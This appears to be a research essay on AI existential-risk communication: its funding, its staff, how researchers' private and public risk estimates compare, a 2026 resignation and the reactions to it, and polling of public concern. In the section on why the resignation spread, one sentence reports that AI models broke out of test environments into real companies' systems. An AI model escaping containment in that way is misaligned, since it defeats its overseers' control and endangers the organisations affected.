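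For comparison, *If you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, an argument for funding political work, cites a $36.6 million Coefficient grant to the research group Redwood Research, more than three times the journalism money and the HITRECORD grant combined. The post's examples were selected to show that research is well funded, and they are among the largest research grants anyone has made, so they don't show what a typical communicator or researcher receives. But they make it hard to argue that donors are funding publicity at the expense of research.

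According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, donors put hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade into nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and turned to social video only recently. Whether the earlier spending was public communication depends on who counts as the public. A briefing for a university department or a think tank meets the definition because it reaches people outside the field and outside government, but hardly anyone would call that audience "the public". The communication effort is long-established and expensive if this spending is included, but small and new if it isn't.

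Election spending raises a similar question on a larger scale. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) found from campaign finance filings that political action committees favouring AI safety had become a major funding force in the American midterms by October 2026. The digest of grantmakers doesn't include these committees' money. An advertisement explaining why a candidate would regulate AI is public communication on almost any definition, but one attacking an opponent over another issue is not, even if the same donors paid for both because of AI.

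#### The critics' totals

The best-known large funding totals come from critics of the field. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, maps organisations that she regards as promoters of "AI doom". Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that a few donors connected with effective altruism had given more than $1 billion. Her October 2026 map shows a total of about $2.9 billion.

The earlier figure covered efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk. Much of that work is research, so an interpretability laboratory (one that examines the inner workings of AI models) could count towards the total along with a group that wants a moratorium. The figure therefore doesn't show how much was spent on communication. If she built the newer map the same way, it doesn't either. It is an estimate of everything donors have spent on AI risk over many years.

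David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI had been manufactured. Supporting that conclusion would require knowing how much of the total went into reaching the public, because money spent on neural network research would not explain why people distrust AI. It would also require evidence that the outreach changed people's minds.

Weiss-Blatt's hostility is a reason to check what she includes, since a wide boundary makes the network look bigger, but her arithmetic shouldn't be dismissed because of it. Manifund, which is run by people sympathetic to AI safety, built its own database, and *Announcing Trace* gives a total of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, from more than 4,500 grants. The agreement is striking, though it may be partly luck, and both sides probably rely on many of the same public grant records. Supporters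 who want to show that publicity is neglected will be inclined to define it narrowly and classify doubtful grants as research.

Trace isn't yet reliable enough to provide a breakdown. Manifund cautions that AI did most of the tagging by cause, that the tags may be wrong, and that the totals for funders who don't report their giving are guesses. For one of these funders, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists an estimated total of $47 million but itemises only 9% of it, so we can't tell how much of the rest went to technical research and how much to public communication.

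Totals are even larger when they include everything a donor funds. The Bull Moose Project, an American political group, put the total for a donor network centred on Coefficient at $5.9 billion, the New York Post reported. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's account deceptive. Even in that account, only $611 million went to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. Coefficient also funds malaria prevention, housing reform and farm animal welfare, and in 2025 those and its other causes received more than half of the roughly $1 billion it directed.

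Leaving out company spending distorts the totals in the other direction. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an older survey of the main philanthropic funds, excludes what AI companies spend and so describes its figures as conservative. Companies employ many technical safety staff who don't appear in grant databases because donors don't pay them, so grant records understate research by an unknown and probably large amount.

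### Hours

The people who matter most to the argument may be researchers who spend a little of their time on public communication. A headcount includes them all simply as researchers. Surveys of scientists could measure that time, but most record whether or how often someone has done an activity, not how long it took.

The Royal Society's *Survey of factors affecting science communication by scientists and engineers* (2006) covered 1,485 researchers in British universities, 74% of whom had taken part in at least one public engagement activity in the previous year. In that figure, a chemist who visited one school counts the same as one with a weekly radio programme. When asked about obstacles, 64% said they needed to spend the time on their research. A fifth agreed that scientists who engage with the public are less well regarded by their colleagues.

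In the United States, the Pew Research Center worked with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) to survey 3,748 AAAS members for *How Scientists Engage the Public* (2015). About a fifth of those invited replied. Of the respondents, 98% talked with members of the public about science at least from time to time, about half had some contact with reporters, 47% used social media to discuss or follow science, and 24% had blogged about it.

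These percentages probably overstate participation. People who enjoy public engagement are more likely to answer a survey about it, and the AAAS encourages it. More importantly, many researchers can take part while each spends very little time on it. Suppose 74% of the 604 technical AI safety workers each gave one full day a year to the public. At 220 working days a year, that would be about two FTEs. If all 604 gave one hour in every 40, it would be 15 FTEs, which is a substantial addition if there are only 49 full-time communicators and a minor one if there are 245.

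Neither survey separately identified people who study existential risk, and both predate most of the AI safety field. The large surveys of AI researchers since then have mainly asked for forecasts and opinions about risk. If one of them has measured the hours that existential-risk researchers spend on public communication, it has not come up in this debate. Someone could easily fill this gap by asking the few hundred people at the organisations on McAleese's list how many hours they had spent on each of interviews, talks, popular writing and meetings with officials in the past month, which is recent enough to remember. The survey would also have to report how many people did not respond.

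Average hours would still hide how uneven the effort is. A handful of well-known scientists give most of the interviews, and one of them might spend half the week on public communication while fifty colleagues spend none. That would count as only half a full-time position, but it could easily be the most valuable half in the field, or the greatest loss to research if the scientist would otherwise have made an important discovery.

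### Other risks

Knowing whether climate, nuclear or biosecurity researchers do more public communication would help. If, for example, the climate field had settled on one communicator for every five scientists after decades of experimenting, that ratio could be compared with AI safety's. The comparison would not be conclusive, because climate campaigners have to change the habits and votes of billions of people, while AI campaigners may only need to restrain a few companies.

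Good figures are scarce. To show how small the AI field is, a reader of McAleese's post compared his totals with the number of people who work on climate change, using a government definition of green jobs. Another reader pointed out that these aren't research jobs. McAleese offered closer comparisons, such as the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000. He got these estimates from ChatGPT, and they cover how many people it takes to solve a technical problem, not how many were explaining it to the public.

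*Climate change engagement of scientists* (Dablander and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 9,220 scientists in 115 countries, is the closest climate research comes to a count of the hours spent on public communication. Many of the scientists had changed how they lived because of climate change, and fewer had taken part in advocacy or activism. The survey covered scientists in every discipline, not only climate specialists, and protesting is only one way of communicating.

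Funding can be compared across risks, but not yet for communication specifically. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) breaks down the $34 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated that year. About $29.4 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity, and roughly $160,000 to other catastrophic risks, which would include nuclear war. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has a fund for nuclear weapons policy but publishes no total for it. On these numbers, biosecurity and nuclear communicators would have far less philanthropic money to compete for than AI communicators, but biosecurity researchers would also have far less than AI researchers.

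The method behind the Survival and Flourishing figures is worth copying. For each cause, the analyst calculated a minimum from the organisations that clearly did mainly that kind of work and a maximum from all that did any of it, then averaged the two. For AI, the minimum and maximum were only $2.5 million apart. The range for public communication would be much wider, since so many organisations do a bit of it, but a wide range with stated reasons would be better than no estimate.

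### Research that is also publicity

All these counts assign each person, grant or hour to a single category, and they would class much of the field's most effective publicity as research. A headcount, for instance, would treat the agentic misalignment study entirely as technical work, although Segerie uses it for lobbying.

McAleese's labels show how arbitrary the split can be. He classes Epoch AI's 20 non-technical staff as forecasters and the AI Futures Project's five as advocates. But the AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, which is both a forecast and one of the most widely read warnings about AI. Relabelling those five as forecasters would cut his count of advocates by 6%.

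If a twentieth of all technical work is really done for its effect on outsiders, that is 30 FTEs, more than the combined staff of PauseAI and MIRI's outreach side. But a lot of the work counted as communication is also useful to researchers, who read popular essays and watch each other's talks.

One could divide each project between research and public communication by asking how much of the work the researchers would have skipped if nobody outside the field would see it. For a paper that proves a theorem, the answer is presumably none. For a demonstration set in a vivid fictional office, it might be quite a lot, such as the choice of scenario and the weeks spent on the write-up and video. Researchers may not know the answer themselves, and they have some reason to understate it, because a study designed to alarm people sounds less trustworthy than one that alarms them unintentionally.

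A funder choosing whom to hire next can avoid much of this trouble because she doesn't need to classify everyone already in the field. She needs to know what the new person will do and what the field will get from it. She needs the totals only if she wants to know how far returns have diminished. In that case, the safest practice is to count dual-purpose work separately and see whether the answer changes when it moves from one side to the other. With 49 communicators and 604 technical staff, reclassifying 30 of the technical staff as communicators raises the threshold for b/a from 0.08 to 0.14. Someone who puts b/a at 0.1 would then no longer see a deficit of communicators.

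## Comparing what researchers believe with what they say in public

Most ways of expanding public communication take money or research time, but getting researchers to say in public what they already believe would take very little of either. If each of the 604 technical staff in McAleese's count spent an hour writing down how dangerous they think AI is and why, the total would be about a third of one person's working year. So if researchers privately think the risk is much greater than they say in public, the field is neglecting some of the communication that would take the least money and time.

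Measuring this private-public gap requires each researcher's honest estimate, given anonymously, and a record of what the same researcher has said in public. Comparing one group's anonymous answers with another group's public statements can be badly misleading. Suppose 900 researchers put the risk of extinction at 1% and 100 put it at 30%, and the only ones who talk to reporters are ten from the second group. Newspaper readers will see a figure of 30%, when the average in the field is 3.9%, even though nobody has exaggerated. If those ten told reporters 30% but privately believed 50%, the published figure would still be far above the field's average, even though they had understated their own estimates.

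A cleaner test would randomly assign people to give estimates either anonymously or for publication under their names. If the named group gave lower numbers or refused to answer more often, that would be good evidence of a gap. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI researchers, so the comparison has to rely on existing surveys and statements.

### Anonymous estimates

The latest large survey with published results dates from October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation ran the survey again in 2024, but it doesn't seem to have released the results. Kauk (2026) still used the 2023 data to compare human answers with those of 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence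 at 10%*.

Grace and colleagues asked about the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general, and 10% when it was about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different random groups answered the two questions, and the change in wording apparently doubled the median. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad.

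The medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. Kauk calculated that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and links it to effective altruism, whose critics think that speculation about the far future distracts from harms such as discrimination. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to take part, and found that most responded at similar rates. This makes bias by age or country less likely, but it can't rule out that worried people in every group were more willing to respond.

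A team at University College London got a very different impression by asking researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since a researcher who puts extinction at 5% may still worry more about fraud and fake videos that she regards as certain. But anyone who quotes only the 2023 medians will give the false impression that most AI researchers worry a great deal about extinction.

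*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more recent but less useful here. In the study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but the examples of catastrophe included a $100 billion financial loss, which is far less severe than extinction.

The table compares survey medians with estimates that well-known people have given under their own names. The tournament figure is from a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite. The named estimates come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

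| Who | Probability of extinction or similar | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, asked about AI advances in general | 5% (median) | None given |
| AI researchers, asked about loss of control | 10% (median) | None given |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament | 3% (median) | By 2100 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | None given |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | None given |
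| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The named estimates are higher than the anonymous ones, the opposite of what we would expect if researchers generally softened their numbers in public. Selection probably explains most of this gap, because people who think the risk is 0.1% rarely announce it and reporters rarely ask them. So the table doesn't show that researchers exaggerate, but it also doesn't support the idea that the public hears a toned-down version of what the typical AI researcher thinks.

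There could still be a gap between what staff at the leading AI companies believe and what they say in public, because they see unreleased models and have more to lose by speaking. The 2023 survey grouped them with thousands of academics. The best evidence about company staff comes from events in the summer and autumn of 2026.

### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 by September. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

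The statement was mildly worded. The signers saw "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but they never mentioned extinction. This makes the statement a possible example of softened language.

But three of the signers, Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, had also signed the 2023 extinction statement (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They can hardly have been hiding in 2026 a fear they had publicly endorsed three years earlier. More likely, the 2026 drafters, unlike those in 2023, wanted signatures from rival companies under a specific request, and chose words that more people would accept.

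Some signers went further in comments they added in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that humanity had to coordinate to survive. But when there were 1,171 signers, only 76 of them, about one in fifteen, had posted a comment.

### The September resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

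He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces the post.

Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, writing "Jacob is correct here" and giving his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

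More replies followed over the next two days, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several of them. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and said his day job had been to think about how to stop that. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought that at the current pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

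Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of this happening very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had reached 100 million people, but X counts views, so someone who scrolls past a post on her phone and again on her laptop is counted twice. The post about softened language had 24.1 million views when Zeteo copied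 it, fewer than the 40.2 million for Hubinger's reply.

Politicians responded to Coxon's resignation within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators the following week. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he had already proposed a ban on superintelligent models before Coxon resigned, but the resignation made the subject easier to raise. It was also new for Cruz and Sanders to be alarmed about the same thing in the same week. Whether the public's views changed too has to be judged from the polls taken afterwards.

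### Statements, attention or candour

There had already been many public statements, so paying for another in 2025 would probably have achieved little. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Amodei gave Axios his 25% figure in September 2025. Hubinger gave a lower figure almost a year later, though his was specifically for extinction and had a deadline. By Lichtenberg's count, Coxon's resignation was at least the fifth notable safety-related exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023.

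The attention that warnings received varied far more than the number of warnings did. Of the three resignation posts with known figures, Coxon's accounts for at least 93% of the views. The median post had 6.1 million views and the mean was about 36 million, so a funder who used either number to predict the reach of the next resignation could be wrong by a factor of six or more. These figures also overstate the typical reach of a warning, because nobody has counted the warnings that only a few hundred people read.

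If returns are this uneven, it makes sense to keep issuing warnings, even though most will have little effect, and to have good explanations ready for when one spreads widely. But it would be a mistake to expect anyone to get another 100 million views on demand.

Lichtenberg's description of Leike's post as "nearly identical" to Coxon's seems too strong. Leike's best-known line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which a reader could take as a complaint about management. Sharma wrote in a letter that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of interconnected crises. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* mocks the letter for its vagueness. Coxon said that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone, and gave a date. His message was both plainer and later than the others, and with only one case we can't tell how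 much each difference mattered.

The replies were also more novel than Coxon's message. The public had heard AI researchers give frightening numbers before, but had rarely seen current employees of one company confirm within hours that a departing colleague had correctly described what they all believed. The replies created the common knowledge that the Center for AI Safety had hoped to create in 2023.

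Zeteo asks what took them so long, which implies that they had kept their concerns to themselves. That is unfair to some of them. Turner's job at DeepMind was to prevent this kind of disaster, which required acknowledging the danger. But the public learns less from a researcher's job in AI safety than from the statement "we do not yet have a plan", and Hubinger's admission became news only because Coxon resigned.

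So the episode is decent evidence that some insiders had been speaking less plainly than they could have. It is much weaker evidence for Coxon's stronger claim, that senior people say one thing to the press and another in private. The support for that claim is his word, after four months at Anthropic and longer at OpenAI, and the agreement of colleagues who mostly confirmed the fear and said little about the press. Marks's remark about seniority also supports it, but that is one person's impression. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was, but they surveyed published authors at all sorts of institutions, while Marks was talking about AI developers.

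### Why this post and not the others

One explanation, which has little to do with extinction, is Lichtenberg's suggestion that Coxon found an audience already inclined to think badly of AI companies. In February and March 2026, opinion turned against data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI companies were building near Americans' homes. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it. By September many Americans were angry about data centers, and by the time Coxon posted, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. Hinton left in 2023, before any of this happened.

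This fits the contrast with 2023 and 2024 well, but the contrast with Sharma less well. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, yet his post got about a sixth as many views as Leike's had two years earlier. Perhaps the anger needed a few more months to build, or perhaps vague letters don't spread. By September, other things had changed too. Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems, which made talk of losing control sound less like science fiction. Reporters were also watching Anthropic closely because it was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

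The other explanation is that repetition makes a claim seem true. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. A related model, the information cascade, can occur even when everyone is rational. Suppose each person has private evidence that is right two times in three, and people announce their views in turn. If the first two both endorse a warning, a third whose own evidence is against it counts two for and one against, and endorses it too. Everyone after that does the same whatever their own evidence, so their endorsements add no information. There is a one in nine chance that the first two were both misled, in which case everyone who follows them is wrong too.

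Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. This means that 100 million views are no reason to believe Coxon rather than Sharma.

Nine insiders replied within 72 hours, and their replies were not independent, since some of them surely spoke because others had. But they had formed their opinions over years of work, so a cascade can explain the timing of their replies without explaining their beliefs. A scattered group of people who were each waiting for someone else to speak first would behave in much the same way.

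The explanations have different consequences for anyone planning communication. If anger about data centers helped the message spread, campaigners should link extinction to electricity bills, as Sherman wants to do. If a lucky early burst of attention started a cascade, they can't plan for it. If plain speaking by insiders spread the message, the field could have done the same years earlier with almost no investment.

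### Contracts and equity

AI companies have some power to keep their staff quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. The following month a group of AI company insiders published an open letter alleging that companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

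Axios' *Scoop* reported that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He offered this as proof that he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value, although he still held equity in OpenAI. Few people can afford to give up shares this way, and more would presumably speak publicly if they had less to lose.

Financial interest can also favour speaking out. Critics of the companies think they talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful and to encourage heavy regulation, which would protect the firms already in the lead. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Readers can't check his sincerity, and a frightened employee and a cynical marketing department might publish similar statements.

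The September replies are hard to reconcile with a general ban on employees sharing opinions. Hubinger, Marks and Wang all posted while working at Anthropic, shortly before its planned listing. Confidentiality probably restricts evidence more than opinion. An employee can say he puts the risk above 10% but can't describe the unreleased model that frightened him. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still considered it reckless to ignore them, given what these people had seen. If confidentiality mainly restricts evidence, the public lacks the reasons behind the numbers, and individual employees won't be able to provide many of them by speaking more frankly.

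### Careers and the Sagan effect

University scientists may fear that speaking to the public will harm their reputations. The "Sagan effect" is the supposed loss of respect among colleagues when a scientist becomes popular with the public. It is named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, who presented the television series *Cosmos*. Members of the National Academy of Sciences voted not to admit him in 1992, and many people blamed his fame. In the Royal Society's 2006 survey, a fifth of scientists agreed that colleagues think less of people who engage with the public.

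Career records give little support to the idea that public outreach harms researchers' careers. Jensen and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, studied several thousand researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those who did more outreach also published more, and their outreach had almost no effect on promotion in either direction. Energetic people may do more of everything, so this doesn't show that outreach makes people better scientists. Researchers whose careers would have suffered if they had spoken publicly may also have kept quiet, so the records wouldn't show that penalty.

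Explaining galaxies is also safer for a researcher than telling people that her own field might kill them. Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A young researcher who warns about extinction on television can therefore expect about half her colleagues to think she is encouraging a misunderstanding, even though some of them presumably put the risk at 5% themselves.

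### Scientific reticence

Scientists may also tone down a warning because they are trained to be cautious, without any thought of money or promotion. The climate scientist James Hansen argued this in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). A lawyer had asked him to name one expert on ice sheets who agreed with him that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with those same experts, which is almost exactly what Coxon describes.

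In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse and colleagues (2013) looked for the same habit in published predictions. They found that scientists' assessments had underestimated some important effects of climate change, and that overestimates were less common. They suggested that scientists value restraint and dispassion so highly that they hold alarming results to a higher standard than reassuring ones.

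Later sea level projections partly support both sides. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, leaving out possible rapid changes in ice flow. By 2021 its likely range for very high emissions went up to about a metre. The earlier figures had been too low, as Hansen thought. But his own illustration of the danger, in which ice losses doubled every decade and raised the sea by about five metres, still looks far too high. The experts who kept quiet in 2007 were too cautious, but they would have been wrong to endorse everything Hansen wrote.

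AI researchers have been too cautious in forecasting capabilities. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. But over the same period, as extinction became a public subject, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Private alarm was therefore not growing among the respondents, though it may have been growing among other researchers.

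### Restraint as honesty

Researchers may also say little in public because they are very uncertain about the risk. Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash from decades of accident records, but there are no such records for superintelligence. According to Axios, a 10% estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", whereas a passenger who heard that number about her flight would get off the plane. A researcher who answers 10% in a survey but won't repeat it on television may worry that the public would mistake it for a measurement, particularly if it came with a date.

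The survey results support Wolfe's refusal to give a number. Estimates that double when the question changes slightly are too unstable to put in a headline, and her refusal may have been the most accurate statement anyone made that week. A private remark is also not necessarily closer to a researcher's true belief than a press interview, since people say things to friends after a bad day that they would withdraw on reflection.

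Still, uncertainty is a poor reason for saying nothing. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the real risk is 1% or 50%. Her overall estimate is then 25.5%, and most people would want to know that someone who understands the technology can't rule out the higher figure. She can be both cautious and candid by giving the range and explaining why it is so wide. It would be dishonest to let listeners think she believes the matter is under control.

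Researchers who aren't worried would also have to be candid. They say at least as little in public as the others, since "AI will probably not kill us" is not very newsworthy. If everyone in the field published an honest estimate, the public would hear from more company employees who are frightened and from a great many academics who put the risk at 1% or less. The average estimate might well be lower than the figures now in the news.

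## Measuring what the public already believes

The public has formed its own views about extinction from AI, however candid researchers have been. The share of Americans who seem to take the danger seriously ranges from 4% to about three-quarters, depending on the question. This is mainly because pollsters measure four different things: whether people think of the danger without prompting (awareness), whether they are concerned when asked, how likely they think it is, and how high it ranks among the issues they care about (salience). For example, a woman who has never thought about AI killing everyone may tell a pollster that she is "somewhat concerned" about it, but still vote based on food prices.

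### Awareness

One way to test awareness is to ask people to name risks without giving them a list. In the summer of 2024 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the population would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. Barten's Existential Risk Observatory had earlier put the figure for AI at about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

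People give different answers when they choose from a list than when they write their own. When the polling company YouGov let people pick up to three causes from a list in 2023, 17% picked AI or robots, nearly twice the share who wrote it down unprompted. Climate change was picked by 38% from the list but written down by 58% without one. Rethink Priorities points out that most people wrote down three causes but picked only about two from YouGov's list, which would lower the list figures in general, yet the figure for AI was still higher. Perhaps people don't think of AI but find it plausible when they see it, or perhaps they do think of it and feel silly writing it down.

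An open-ended question also misses people who know the argument. Someone with three blanks to fill may write nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and still be able to explain how an AI system might escape control. So 9% is more like a lower bound on the share who have heard of the danger than an estimate of it. These surveys also all predate the events of 2026.

### Concern when asked

YouGov usually asks people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Rethink Priorities (2023) objected that an answer could reflect how probable someone thinks this is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 Americans how much they worried in daily life about any negative effects of AI, and estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all. That same month, 46% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about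 extinction.

Some people seem to be concerned about whatever the pollster mentions. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans that April about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66%, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. But 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine. Earlier in the same poll, before any cause came up, only 43% were concerned about the human race ending. Logically, that figure should be at least as high as the 66% for nuclear weapons.

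The same oddity may have appeared in 2026. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and 45% were concerned that AI in particular would, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

Replacing "will" with "could" matters much more. In an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, according to the radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Someone who puts the risk at 1% can agree with that without being concerned that AI will end the human race.

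Some changes of wording make little difference. When YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause in AI development, 57% supported a pause after reading no arguments, 61% after reading the technology leaders' fears, and 60% after reading both the fears and the critics' reply. But a few days earlier, 69% had supported a pause when asked the version with only the fears, in a larger poll with different questions around it.

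### Three years of one question

Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, as Our World in Data notes, and most surveys measure opinion only once. The best series on extinction starts with YouGov (2023), which asked a very large sample its question on April 3 and repeated it that November. The December 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, the two 2025 figures from YouGov (2025), and the latest full result from YouGov (2026).

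| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Sample | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% | 20,810 | US adults |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 46% | 1,000 | US adult citizens |
| November 20, 2023 | 43% | 1,989 | US adults |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36% | 1,110 | US adults |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 37% | 1,132 | US adult citizens |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% | 1,112 | US adult citizens |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% | 1,099 | US adult citizens |

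The wording is essentially the same throughout, but YouGov polled all adults in some surveys and only citizens in others. This probably matters little, because two polls taken days apart in April 2023, one of each population, gave the same result. In the second poll, YouGov also asked about a pause in AI development after the extinction question instead of before it, so that the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" could not influence the answers about extinction, and the result was still the same.

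Each of the smaller polls has a margin of error of about four points, so a change between two of them is likely to be real only if it is about six points or more. By that standard, concern fell between 2023 and the end of 2024 and had recovered by April 2026. The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 is borderline, and the difference between the last two readings could easily be sampling error.

So concern in April 2026 was the same as three years earlier, despite the extinction statement and much other publicity in between. The publicity may still have had an effect, since concern might otherwise have stayed at 36%. The starting point may also have been unusually high, because the first poll came soon after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter.

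The people who know AI best are not the least concerned about it, so growing familiarity with chatbots may not explain the dip. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In December 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Age may explain some of this, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned.

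By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If moderates fell between the two, the national figure was probably around 50%.

### The claim that concern halved

Some campaigners cite a much steeper fall in public concern about losing control of AI, from 67% to 36% in two years. They attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation and take them as a sign that warnings about catastrophe put people off.

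People usually cite a single survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, apparently the one in Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). One survey can produce the 36% but can't measure a change over two years, so the 67% must come from somewhere else. People repeat that figure without giving the earlier survey's question, countries or sample, and without those details there is no basis for treating the two numbers as comparable.

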